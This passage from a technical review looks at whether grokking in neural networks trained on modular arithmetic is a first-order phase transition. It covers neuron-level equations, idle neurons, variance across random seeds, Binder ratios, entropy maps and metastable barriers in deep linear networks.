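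dU/dt ≈ CWV̄ − λU

dV/dt ≈ CWŪ − λV

dW/dt ≈ CUV − λW,

where λ is the strength of weight decay, C that of the pull from the data, and a bar marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the phase. Each wave grows through the product of the other two and shrinks through weight decay.

If the three waves are aligned and have the same height x, the equations become

dx/dt = Cx² − λx.

The wave grows only if x is greater than λ/C. Below this threshold it shrinks to zero and stays there. In the earlier example, neuron A starts at a height of 0.002 and neuron B at 0.001, so only A ever becomes tuned if the threshold is 0.0015. At a threshold of 0.0009 both grow, but the equation predicts runaway growth nearly four times as late for B as for A, compared with twice as late without weight decay.

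The threshold resembles the barrier in Rubin and colleagues' theory, where weight decay also holds unspecialised neurons near zero. But nothing here keeps the two states equally favourable. Without noise to carry neurons across the threshold, the final share of tuned neurons depends on how many started above it.

The share of neurons that pass the threshold can still change smoothly with the training conditions. Wang and colleagues show that replacing a fraction of the labels with random ones weakens the average pull by that fraction. With 10% random labels, the threshold is about 11% higher, so somewhat fewer neurons should pass it. As with unequal outgoing weights, a rising share therefore does not prove a lever rule. The threshold may also rise during training, because the pull weakens as the faster neurons fit the target, so a slow neuron that starts above the threshold could end up below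 it.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 hidden neurons on 80% of the table for p = 113, with random labels on 10% of the training examples. The outcome depended strongly on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The network fitted all the training labels but got almost no test examples right |
| 0.0001 | It fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and generalised |
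| 0.0005 | It generalised and ignored the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | Training failed to converge |

Over 2,000 epochs, most individual neurons shrank towards zero. A few grew, and those had spectra concentrated on one frequency. The correctly labelled examples drove nearly all of this growth. This left a layer of mostly inactive neurons with a small tuned minority, much like droplets in a vapour.

They also tested their equations on a network of 50 neurons trained on the full table for p = 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency. For 93% of these, the simplified equations predicted the correct frequency from the starting weights alone. This suggests that the course of training, not an equilibrium between two states, determined these neurons' frequencies.

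The equations are approximations for small weights, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they hold throughout training. The equations explain well how neurons begin to differ, but whether those differences last has to be checked in fully trained networks.

### Idle neurons in a finished network

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, studied how many neurons take part in the finished circuit. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on 60% of the table for p = 31, using the Adam optimiser with weight decay. To count the neurons in use, they measured the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights in the first hidden layer and calculated

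participation = (Σaⱼ)² / (256 × Σaⱼ²).

If all 256 neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, the participation is 1. If half have weights of the same size and the rest have weights of zero, it is 0.5. Multiplying the participation by 256 gives an effective number of neurons.

The standard networks had a participation of about 0.60, or 154 effective neurons. About 84 neurons had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size. This division developed during the grokking delay, as participation fell from 0.997 when the network first fitted its training examples to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%. Participation changed little afterwards, even in runs of 200,000 epochs.

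The two groups of neurons appear as the network generalises and then persist, but this is weaker evidence for a mixed phase than it seems, because Sager and colleagues found that the size of the idle group depends on the learning rule. The learning rule is the method that calculates each neuron's training signal, together with the optimiser that turns that signal into weight changes. At every step, they rescaled the training signals to give every neuron in the layer a signal of the same strength, without changing the signals' directions. Participation rose to 0.99, or 254 effective neurons. The networks still used Fourier waves to add, and their test accuracy was only about two percentage points lower.

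They conclude that a neuron stays in use when its training signal is strong relative to its weight decay. Two further experiments support this. When they adjusted only each neuron's weight decay, without changing the training signals, participation again rose to 0.99. When they equalised the signals but kept each neuron's original ratio of signal to weight decay, participation stayed at 0.57.

The intervention also worked on networks that had already grokked. Within 300 epochs of the switch, participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The training data had not changed, so the amount of data cannot by itself determine how many neurons are idle.

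In ReLU networks, the loss does not determine this number, because it is the same for a few strong neurons as for many weak copies of them, even with weight decay included. Suppose one neuron is replaced with two copies whose incoming and outgoing weights are all smaller by a factor of √2. Each copy produces half the original output, so the network computes the same function, and the sum of the squared weights is unchanged. Accordingly, the training loss and the overall size of the weights differed by only a few percent between the standard and equalised networks. With squaring neurons, two copies would need about 26% more squared weight than one neuron, so weight decay would favour fewer, stronger neurons.

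Outgoing weights do not show whether a neuron is tuned, because a neuron with a perfect wave can have outgoing weights near zero and therefore no effect, so Sager and colleagues also checked the Fourier spectra. On average, the strongest frequency held 67% of the power in a neuron's incoming weights in the standard networks and 88% in the equalised ones. They also removed neurons one at a time and measured the change in the correct answer's score. The effects were spread over more neurons after equalisation, which confirms that the computation had spread and not just the weights.

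Removing the idle neurons left test accuracy unchanged, so they do not seem to store answers that the network needs for generalising. They act more like spare capacity, which helped when Sager and colleagues retrained the networks on subtraction. The standard networks reached 90% test accuracy after about 650 epochs, while those with their idle neurons removed needed about 1,200.

### What a mixed phase would still have to explain

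A snapshot can show two groups of neurons because neurons grow at different times, and weak training signals can leave a group of neurons idle in a finished network. Evidence for a mixed phase would have to include something these effects don't explain, such as the share of specialised neurons returning to the same value after a disturbance.

An experimenter could test this by adding specialised neurons to a network that has settled. They would copy the weights of specialised neurons into some idle ones, then scale down all the copies so that the network's output stays the same. If feedback from the discrepancy fixes the share of specialised neurons, some neurons should lose their waves until the old share returns. If the share only reflects the starting weights or the learning rule, the extra neurons may stay specialised, or decline for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. Removing specialised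 neurons would be less informative, because the error would increase and, in almost any network, other neurons would then specialise to replace them.

The share of idle neurons also needs a baseline. A third of the neurons were idle in the standard networks of Sager and colleagues, even though 60% of the table was enough for reliable grokking, while none were idle in the ReLU network that He and colleagues trained on the full table. Idle neurons near the critical dataset size are therefore evidence for a mixed phase only if their number differs from the number in networks trained by the same rule on much more data, and changes with the amount of data as the theory predicts.

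Such a test should use the noisy training that the theory of Rubin and colleagues assumes. In their main runs, both Nanda and colleagues and Sager and colleagues used the whole training set at every step. Networks trained with so little noise might never reach a mixture, even if the mixture were the equilibrium state.

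## Differences between random seeds near the critical training fraction

Fifty networks that differ only in their random seeds each give a different result when trained near the critical training fraction. The spread is easy to measure because it requires only one number per network, and several studies from 2026 use it to judge what kind of transition grokking is.

### Why the outcomes have one peak or two

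If each network either learns the rule or doesn't, depending on its seed, a histogram of final test accuracy has one peak near zero and another near 100%. More training data raises the share of networks in the upper peak without moving either peak. If more data instead improves all the networks gradually, the histogram has a single peak that moves upwards.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The distribution of accuracy across seeds had two peaks, which remained when accuracy was replaced with a continuous measure of error. As the transformers grew, the most common accuracy jumped, while the share of seeds that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually. More data had a similar effect on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The team trained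 it 80 times after randomising its last layer. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored close to zero on such questions. At 10% the copies split into two clusters, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better.

Stopping training at a fixed step can also produce two peaks in the distribution of test accuracy across seeds. Test accuracy often rises quickly once it starts to rise, so at any given step most networks either haven't started improving or have already finished. The two peaks may then mean only that some seeds take longer than others.

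In either case the mixture is one of networks, and the neurons within each network could all be alike.

### Finite-size scaling and the Binder ratio

A small system can't show a perfectly sharp transition. Physicists therefore simulate systems of several sizes and compare how quickly the order parameter changes in each, a method called finite-size scaling. As the system grows, the change keeps getting steeper if the transition is real, but stays gradual if it is a smooth crossover.

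The Binder ratio, usually called the Binder cumulant, helps to locate the transition. For an order parameter m measured in many samples, it is

U = 1 − mean(m⁴) / (3 × mean(m²)²).

U is 0 when a magnet's magnetisation m follows a normal distribution around zero, and 2/3 when every sample is fully magnetised, half up and half down. At a continuous transition, U is nearly the same for every size, so the curves for different sizes cross there. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains that at a first-order transition, the distribution of m has two peaks and U has a pronounced minimum.

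The connection between peaks and minima is looser for a quantity that is not symmetric around zero. Here are four invented samples of ten networks each:

| Sample | Values of m | U |
|---|---|---|
| One peak, far from zero | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 0.60 |
| The same peak, with 4 subtracted from every value | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | −0.30 |
| Two equal peaks | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0.36 |
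| Two unequal peaks | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | −1.39 |

U depends on distances from zero, not from the sample mean. It is negative when most values lie close to zero and a few lie much further away, whether those few form a second peak or only a tail.

### Nearly ten thousand transformers

Bi and colleagues applied these methods to grokking, treating the modulus p as the system size. They trained the same two-layer transformer on addition for 13 primes from 53 to 251, at ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds per combination, for a total of 6,500 networks. A finer sweep added 3,300 networks, covering six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

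Their order parameter is the spectral head-tail contrast. To calculate it, they give a trained network up to 7,600 problems that it has not seen and record the 128 numbers it computes for each problem just before the output layer. They then find the independent directions in which these numbers vary and rank them by variance. The contrast is

m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others).

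If the variance is spread evenly over all 128 directions, m is ln(5/123), or −3.2. It is 0 if the top five directions hold half the variance, and 2.2 if they hold 90%. Bi and colleagues expect m to rise when a network replaces memorised answers with a few Fourier waves, because its activity then concentrates in fewer directions.

The contrast rose with the training fraction, and more steeply for larger primes p. The Binder curves of different primes crossed near a fraction of 0.39 in the first sweep and near 0.418 in the finer one, where the crossings were closer together. The crossing point did not shift significantly with p. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar patterns, but their curves crossed at somewhat higher fractions than those for addition.

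To test for a smooth crossover, they calculated the variance of m between seeds and took its peak for each prime. In a crossover this peak should level off as p grows, while in a true transition it should grow as a power of p. They fitted both curves and compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on fit. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the finer one. If each prime contributes one peak, the crossover curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first sweep and 16 times in the finer one.

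This is strong evidence against the crossover curve that Bi and colleagues tested, although the larger difference comes from only six primes. That curve has the form 1 − e^(−bp), which never grows faster than linearly in p. If the variance grew faster than that over the tested range and levelled off later, the power law would still fit better. They therefore present the comparison as a test of one simple kind of crossover.

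### A negative minimum without a second peak

The Binder ratio gave mixed evidence on whether the transition is first-order. In the first sweep, Bi and colleagues extrapolated its minimum to infinite p and obtained 0.0006, with an error of 0.157, which leans towards a continuous transition. But that sweep included no training fractions between 0.40 and 0.50, so it could have missed a narrow minimum near 0.42. In the finer sweep, the minimum was negative for the two largest primes and the extrapolation gave −0.67, with an error of 0.11, which a first-order transition could explain. However, the distribution of m across seeds had only one peak at every point of that sweep, and Bi and colleagues left the order of the transition undecided.

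These two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose the networks do fall into two sharp states, and m is r times as far from zero in one state as in the other. As the shares of the two states vary, the lowest possible value of U is

1 − (1 + r²)² / (12r²).

This equals −0.67 when r is about 4.24, and U reaches it when 5% of the networks, or two or three in a group of 50 seeds, are in the state further from zero. One of Bi and colleagues' two tests for a second peak would miss them because it requires a wide gap with balanced numbers of seeds on either side. The other test, a smoothed histogram, might show a small bump, but two or three networks are hard to distinguish from a tail.

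A tail alone could also produce the negative value, as in the second sample in the table. In simulations of a quantum magnet, Beach, Alet and colleagues (2008, *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice*) found a negative Binder ratio together with a single-peaked histogram, and concluded that the transition was continuous.

Testing larger systems normally helps to show whether a transition is first-order, but this check may not work for grokking. According to *Hilbert Space Fragmentation and Ashkin-Teller Criticality in Fluctuation Coupled Ising Models* (2019), a negative minimum confirms a first-order transition only if it deepens in proportion to the system's volume. In a magnet, it deepens because the magnetisation of the disordered state shrinks towards zero as the magnet grows. There is no obvious reason why the contrast of a memorising network would shrink in the same way.

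Finding two peaks would not have proved that the transition is discontinuous either. *Critical behavior of O(2)xO(N) symmetric models* cites two-dimensional magnets that show two peaks even at fairly large sizes, although their transitions are known to be continuous.

The missing second peak, which Bi and colleagues treat as a lack of evidence for coexistence, is evidence only against coexistence between networks. Each network could still have a mixed phase within it.

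### What the contrast measures

The contrast m is an unusual order parameter because its zero point depends on how many directions one chooses to count as the top group. Counting more than five raises every value of m and so changes U. Bi and colleagues found that three directions gave results consistent with five, while ten separated the networks less clearly. They also describe the contrast as positive, but by definition it is negative whenever the top five directions hold less than half of the variance.

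Two networks that have both learned the rule perfectly can also differ in contrast. Each Fourier frequency needs one direction for its cosine and one for its sine. In an idealised network with three equally strong frequencies, six directions share all the variance equally, so m is ln(5/1), or 1.6. With five such frequencies, there are ten directions and m is 0. Some of the variation between seeds could therefore come from how many frequencies each network uses, rather than from how well it generalises.

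All 50 seeds share the same training cells at each prime and fraction, so any peculiarity of those cells affects all 50 networks and can look like an effect of the prime or the fraction. Training on several random selections of cells for each prime and fraction would show how much the choice of cells matters.

The contrast also doesn't measure what individual neurons do. A direction in the 128 numbers usually combines the activity of many neurons, so m could have the same value whether every neuron in the hidden layer carries a wave or only a few do.

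### Forty thousand steps for every size

Training lasted at most 40,000 steps, with batches of 512 examples. At a training fraction of 0.40, the training set has 1,123 cells at the smallest size, p = 53, and 63,043 at the largest, p = 397. A full run therefore goes through the training set about 18,000 times at the smallest size but about 325 times at the largest, which may explain some of the differences between sizes.

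Runs could end early only after the network had grokked and its contrast had settled. Bi and colleagues trained networks that had not grokked for the full 40,000 steps and no further. They averaged m over roughly the last 1,000 steps of each run to get the network's final value. A network that was changing during those steps would get an intermediate value, and several such networks could fill the gap between two peaks.

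The crossing is also well above the smallest amount of data from which transformers have generalised. At p = 113, a fraction of 0.39 is about 4,980 examples, whereas Varma and colleagues obtained semi-grokking, and eventually full generalisation, with 1,500 to 2,050. The crossing may therefore show how much data this transformer needs to generalise within 40,000 steps, and it is probably not the critical dataset size.

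### Seeds that change sides because of rounding

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied a transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough to train hundreds of times. The main task was addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 cells used for training. Ootani counted a run as successful if its test accuracy reached 70% at any point within 1,200 to 1,500 epochs. Training accuracy was only slightly ahead of test accuracy as both rose, so these runs are hardly grokking in the strict sense.

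The share of successful seeds depended strongly on weight decay. It was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. More data also helped. On a harder task with four inputs, (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, four of ten seeds succeeded with 2,000 examples and all ten with 3,000.

To compare successful networks with failed ones, Ootani trained 42 networks on addition modulo 7 and another 42 on addition modulo 10. Of the modulo 7 networks, 39 generalised and 3 memorised. Of the modulo 10 networks, only 5 generalised and 37 memorised. The generalising networks' outputs were more concentrated on a single frequency. Ootani acknowledges that this is partly true by definition, because the right answers are periodic. The comparison is between whole networks, so it does not show whether any of them contained both kinds of neuron.

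These counts of successes and failures depend on the accuracy threshold. When Ootani raised it from 70 to 80%, the success rate at a weight decay of 0.1 fell from 90 to 70%, so two of those ten networks must have peaked at an accuracy between the two thresholds. However, there are only 20 test cells, so each one changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

Ootani then repeated runs with the same seed, starting weights and data, changing only how the computer rounded its sums. Using four processor threads instead of one changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the tiny rounding errors. With one thread 74 of 300 seeds succeeded, and with four threads 81 did, but 49 seeds switched between success and failure. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor, at a weight decay of 0.1, changed the number of successful seeds from 86 to 85 out of 100, but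 19 seeds had a different outcome.

If the seed had no influence, we would expect about 115 changes in the thread comparison and 25 in the processor comparison, given these success rates. The seed therefore had a clear influence in the first comparison but only a weak one in the second. A seed that fails does not necessarily have bad starting weights, since runs with the same starting weights and training examples can succeed or fail depending on rounding.

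### Weight decay and the share of successful seeds

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured how the probability of grokking depends on weight decay. The main sweep trained 210 transformers on half of the addition table for p = 97, using 13 strengths of weight decay and 10 to 30 seeds at each. The share that grokked followed an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at a weight decay of 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200). At a strength of 10, training failed in a different way, with all attention heads (the parts that combine information from different inputs) showing identical patterns.

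Other kinds of network also had a range in which only some seeds succeeded. Verma trained ten LSTMs, networks that read their inputs one at a time, at each of seven strengths:

| Weight decay | 0.015 or less | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs that grokked, out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

Such a curve may arise because weight decay determines which solution is favoured, with a threshold that varies somewhat between seeds. But weight decay also speeds up grokking, so the curve could instead show how many seeds finish grokking before training ends.

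Verma's own calculation supports the explanation based on speed. It assumes that a network groks once its weights have completed 99% of their decline towards their final size, and that this decline is exponential. To finish within T steps, the weight decay must then be at least

λ_c = 4.6 / (ηκT),

where η is the learning rate and κ is a factor fitted to observed training runs. With η = 0.001, κ = 18.6 and T = 20,000, the threshold is 0.0124, which lies inside the measured interval. Doubling the length of training would halve it. The fit is loose, since κ ranged from 8.1 to 19.2 across five seeds and two of them gave thresholds outside the interval. Verma therefore calls the calculation a consistency check and not a derivation.

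Kataria conjectured that memorisation is stable below a weight decay of about 1.0, so longer training would not lead to grokking. The experiments can't establish this because they ended at 150,000 steps, when 59 of 356 runs had not grokked. Kataria also reran ten configurations with five seeds each. Near the boundary, the standard deviation of the grokking time was 18% of the mean, enough that the seed could determine whether a run grokked before the cutoff.

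### What happens to slow seeds with more training

Bi and colleagues stopped training at 40,000 steps, and when every seed failed, Ootani succeeded by adding data or weight decay. Neither approach shows what the failed networks would have done with more training. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, allowed much longer runs on 20% of the addition table for p = 97.

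Five networks with two hidden layers had up to 400,000 steps. Three of them reached 99% test accuracy after 22,000, 28,000 and 34,000 steps, and a fourth took 212,000. The fifth had not done so when training ended. Five transformers with up to 600,000 steps all succeeded, after 32,000, 36,000, 46,000, 76,000 and 80,000 steps. An earlier cut-off would have given a different picture:

| Networks | Successful by step 40,000 | Successful by the end |
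|---|---|---|
| Five with two hidden layers | 3 | 4 |
| Five transformers | 2 | 5 |

All three transformers that would have counted as failures at 40,000 steps succeeded later. Manir and Rupa's steps are not equivalent to Bi and colleagues', because Manir and Rupa used the whole training set at every step and trained on less of the table. But their results show how a cut-off can divide networks that differ in speed into apparent successes and failures. The one network that never succeeded might have been stuck, or it might have needed still more time, as one of Varma and colleagues' semi-grokked transformers did.

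Networks can also lose the ability to generalise with more training. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs, with five seeds at each of four strengths of weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. By the end, 16 could still generalise and 4 had lost the ability. Losses were most common at a weight decay of 1.0, where two of the five networks lost it.

Some studies analyse only selected seeds, which also changes the distribution of outcomes. For one of its tasks, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 508 seeds and kept the 24 that met all its criteria for clear grokking. This is reasonable for studying clean transitions, but it can discard networks that stop at intermediate accuracy, where a mixed phase would be most likely to appear.

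## Whether a barrier separates memorising from generalising states

A network that still fails on unseen examples after long training may be stuck behind a barrier, or it may be moving slowly towards the general rule without one. If grokking is a first-order transition, as Rubin and colleagues argue, a free-energy barrier should separate the two phases, whereas slow relaxation needs no barrier. Bi and colleagues' statistics across random seeds did not settle the order of the transition, but two other groups have studied the barrier more directly. One looked for a barrier in transformers and found none, and the other built one into a simpler network.

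### Barriers in loss, entropy and free energy

A loss barrier separates two states if every path between them passes through weights with a higher loss (including any weight penalty). An entropy barrier separates them if some paths avoid a rise in loss, but so few weight settings lie on those paths that a network moving at random rarely reaches one. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number, or volume, of weight settings of a given kind.

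The free energy of a group of states is E − TS, where E is the loss, S is the entropy and T is the strength of the training noise. The probability of the group is proportional to e^(S − E/T).

At T = 0.001, a rise in loss of 0.01 and a drop in entropy of 10 give the same free-energy barrier, and either makes the states in between about 22,000 times rarer. Halving the noise level T makes crossing the loss barrier another 22,000 times rarer, but does not make crossing the entropy bottleneck any rarer.

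### Long delays without any barrier

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Its loss is bowl-shaped, with one minimum and no barrier.

The delay arises because the model has more weights than training examples. Some combinations of weights don't affect the training outputs, so the training error can fall to zero while these combinations keep their random starting values and distort predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks these combinations, and each step shrinks them by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.001, shrinking them tenfold takes about 23,000 steps. Xu and colleagues prove that weaker weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long, so the length of a plateau is not evidence of a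 barrier.

Some grokking runs provide evidence against a loss barrier. Gradient descent on the whole training set, with small enough steps, never raises the loss it minimises. If a network trained this way first memorises and later generalises, it has moved between the two states without crossing a loss barrier. This argument doesn't apply to training with large steps, small random batches or adaptive optimisers, all of which can raise the loss.

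### Counting weight settings

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), describes a search for an entropy barrier. They trained a one-layer transformer on three tasks modulo 67: x + y, x² + y and x³ + xy² + y. The training data was half of the 4,489 possible input pairs. The network grokked on the first two tasks, with a longer delay on the second, and never learned the third.

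They wanted to know how many weight settings give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Sampling weights at random would almost never produce a network with a low training loss, so they used Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles and divides the possible combinations of loss and accuracy into rectangular bins. Each visit to a bin raises the estimate of its entropy, and the slope of this estimate pushes the weights towards bins they have visited less. Once the weights visit all bins about equally often, the estimate matches the true entropy up to a constant. Computing the three entropy maps took about 16,000 GPU hours.

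The method steers the weights using the test answers as well as the training loss, so it can reach generalising states that ordinary training reaches only slowly. Bounds on the weights keep the volumes finite.

For both tasks that the network could learn, ordinary training followed an L-shaped path across the map: training loss fell first while test accuracy stayed low, and then test accuracy rose at low loss. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy as test accuracy rose. At low training loss, generalising weight settings also far outnumbered those that training had reached during memorisation. On the third task, even the most numerous low-loss settings failed to generalise.

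An equilibrium or metastable memorising phase should appear as a separate hump in the map, with a dip between it and the generalising phase. Zhang and colleagues saw no such dip, and the accuracy of the most numerous settings did not jump as the training loss fell. They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition. In their glass account, memorisation lasts because gradients become very small once the training loss is low, so the network takes a long time to reach the better states.

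They also sampled networks with the weight norm held at 30, which largely removes grokking. Training then stayed close to the most numerous states throughout, as a liquid would if it cooled slowly enough to avoid becoming glass.

### Why a mixture could produce the same map

The absence of a dip is good evidence that these transformers had no metastable memorising phase of the kind the map could reveal. It is weaker evidence against a first-order transition in general, and even weaker evidence against a mixed phase.

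One reason is that the map uses training loss as its energy. When water freezes, the share of ice jumps at 0 °C if plotted against temperature, but grows smoothly if plotted against the heat removed, because most states at any energy in between are mixtures of ice and water. A smooth curve of accuracy against energy is therefore compatible with a first-order transition. Ruling one out would require plotting accuracy against temperature, which follows from the slope of entropy against loss.

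Rubin and colleagues calculated minima for single neurons, but Zhang and colleagues treat them as states of the whole network. If neurons cross their barriers one at a time, the network can change in many small steps. Its accuracy could then rise smoothly, with no dip in the entropy map, even though every specialised neuron had crossed a barrier.

A barrier can also lie within a single bin, because two networks with the same training loss and test accuracy may have quite different weights. The map does not show whether a short route connects them. For example, networks with 50% test accuracy might form two separate regions, one easy to reach from memorising weights and the other from generalising ones.

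The training fraction matters too. Half the table may be far above the range of fractions in which memorisation is metastable. Varma and colleagues trained their semi-grokked transformers on only 12 to 16% of the table, and nobody has made an entropy map at those fractions.

Finally, the map counts every weight setting inside the walls equally. In the equilibrium that Rubin and colleagues study, large weights are less probable, as they are under weight decay, and this can create or remove a dip. If intermediate networks were as numerous as the others but needed larger weights, the map would show no barrier even though there would be one under weight decay. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the role of explicit penalties remains unclear and that they did not test Rubin and colleagues' tasks.

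### Swapping weights during training

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the glass account by following networks through training. They trained the same type of transformer on 70% of the table for x² + y modulo 67 and averaged over 20 runs.

After memorisation, the networks' weights hardly moved. The distance they moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and eventually to about 0.0001. Their path also became nearly straight.

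Chan and colleagues then copied networks at different times and gave each copy its own small random disturbances. Copies made at the start of training drifted apart in two stages, with a plateau in between. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for much longer. Physicists call this effect ageing, and it also occurs in glasses, which respond more slowly the longer they have existed.

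These observations are consistent with a glass, but a smooth, narrow valley could also produce many of them. A network drifting down such a valley would move slowly and in a straight line, and small disturbances would die out. The ridge-regression model shows that slow drift alone can delay generalisation.

Chan and colleagues swapped weights during training, much as glass physicists swap particles to speed up simulations. Whenever the path in a layer became too straight, they randomly swapped about 1% of that layer's weights, and undid the swap if the training loss rose above its value at the start of training. The networks generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for standard training with weight decay. Adding strong random noise to the weights had a similar effect.

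The swaps keep the same set of weight values in each layer, so they do not work by directly shrinking the weights. But they cannot show whether a barrier exists, because a swap moves the network to a distant point in a single step, which could carry it over a barrier or along a flat valley. Swaps may also help by repeatedly damaging the memorised solution.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier built WanD, an optimiser that explores with random motion. It largely removed the grokking delay, but the network still took about 2,000 steps to generalise, as it did with standard training. The delay must therefore have shrunk mainly because the network fitted its training examples later. The network's weight norm rose to about 175, so generalisation did not depend on small weights.

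### Paths, overlaps and basins

Another way to look for a barrier is to search for a low-loss path between two trained networks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports such a path between two independently trained networks that had grokked addition modulo 97. Along the whole path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. Different generalising solutions may therefore belong to one connected region, but the result does not show whether a barrier separates them from memorising solutions, because both networks had already generalised.

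*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* measures the barrier between two networks as the largest rise in test loss along a straight line between their weights. Both networks have already reached 95% test accuracy, so this measurement does not show whether a barrier separates memorising from generalising states. A straight line can also exaggerate a barrier, because the loss may rise less along a curved path.

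*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, 2026) compared the weights of independently trained transformers. In some glassy systems, the similarity between independent copies varies widely because the copies settle into many different states. The test was inconclusive, partly because the software reordered the neurons without reordering their biases (constants added to the neurons' inputs), which changed what the networks computed.

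Their comparison of predictions did not have this fault. At a training fraction of 40%, memorising networks gave the same answer to only 2.3% of unseen problems, compared with about 0.9% expected by chance. After grokking, they agreed on all of them. The memorising state is therefore a large collection of different functions. A glass would also have many different configurations, but so would an ordinary disordered phase such as a vapour, where no two snapshots show the molecules in the same places.

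Cullen and colleagues ask which of two near-zero-loss regions, or basins, an equilibrium network would prefer. For a basin with training loss L and n examples, the free energy is approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where the local learning coefficient λ is smaller for basins in which more weight settings fit the data almost equally well. If two basins have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ wins once n is large enough, and the switch can be first-order. In their experiments on squaring networks, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as the networks generalised.

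For K neurons, Cullen and colleagues give a memorising coefficient of at most pK/2. Their generalising coefficient is K(3p − 1)/2, about three times that limit, which would favour memorisation. But the two are hard to compare because only the memorising formula holds the incoming weights fixed, and a generalising network that needs fewer neurons would have a smaller coefficient. Cullen and colleagues leave the movement between basins to the optimiser and do not measure a barrier.

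### Two stable states in a deep linear network

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that there is a barrier and that random training noise eventually carries the network over it. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but the loss landscape is different.

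This single matrix splits into separate features, called modes. Let η be the strength of one feature in the data and λ the strength with which the network has learned it. If L layers share the work equally, each contributes a factor of λ^(1/L), and the loss for this feature is

E(λ) = ½(λ − η)² + (Lβ/2)λ^(2/L),

where β is the strength of weight decay. Ersoy and Wiesner leave out the factor L in their main formula but include it in an appendix. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, give the weight cost with this factor, and the next equation requires it. Setting the slope of E to zero gives

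λ − η + βλ^(2/L − 1) = 0.

With two layers the last exponent is zero, so the only solution is λ = η − β and there is no barrier. With three layers, the equation becomes

β = (η − λ)λ^(1/3).

The right-hand side is zero at λ = 0, rises to a peak at λ = η/4 and returns to zero at λ = η. For any β below the peak value, 3(η/4)^(4/3), the equation has two solutions. The larger is a minimum of the loss, and the smaller is the top of a barrier between that minimum and another at λ = 0. The minimum at λ = 0 exists because the penalty's slope, βλ^(−1/3), grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The feature therefore has two stable values, one learned and one unlearned.

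Substituting the equation for β into the loss gives a simple result for both solutions:

E(λ) − E(0) = λ(η/2 − λ).

The two minima are level when the larger solution is η/2, which happens at β = (η/2)^(4/3). For a feature of strength 0.8, the numbers are:

| Weight decay β | λ at the top of the barrier | λ at the learned minimum | Barrier height from λ = 0 | Loss at the learned minimum, relative to λ = 0 |
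|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.00005 | 0.77 | 0.00002 | −0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.017 | 0.56 | 0.006 | −0.09 |
| 0.295 | 0.064 | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.00 |
| 0.32 | 0.093 | 0.34 | 0.028 | +0.02 |

Above β = 0.351 the learned state disappears. Between 0.295 and 0.351 it survives, but the unlearned state has the lower loss.

### Trapped runs and escape times

Ersoy and Wiesner trained three-layer networks on data with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. Networks with random starting weights learned both in about 10 epochs. To trap a network without the weaker feature, they first trained it with weight decay just strong enough to remove that feature, then reduced the weight decay. The network took about 5,500 epochs to learn the missing feature, and learned it abruptly. A network that had lost both features needed more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first and more than 10,000 to learn both.

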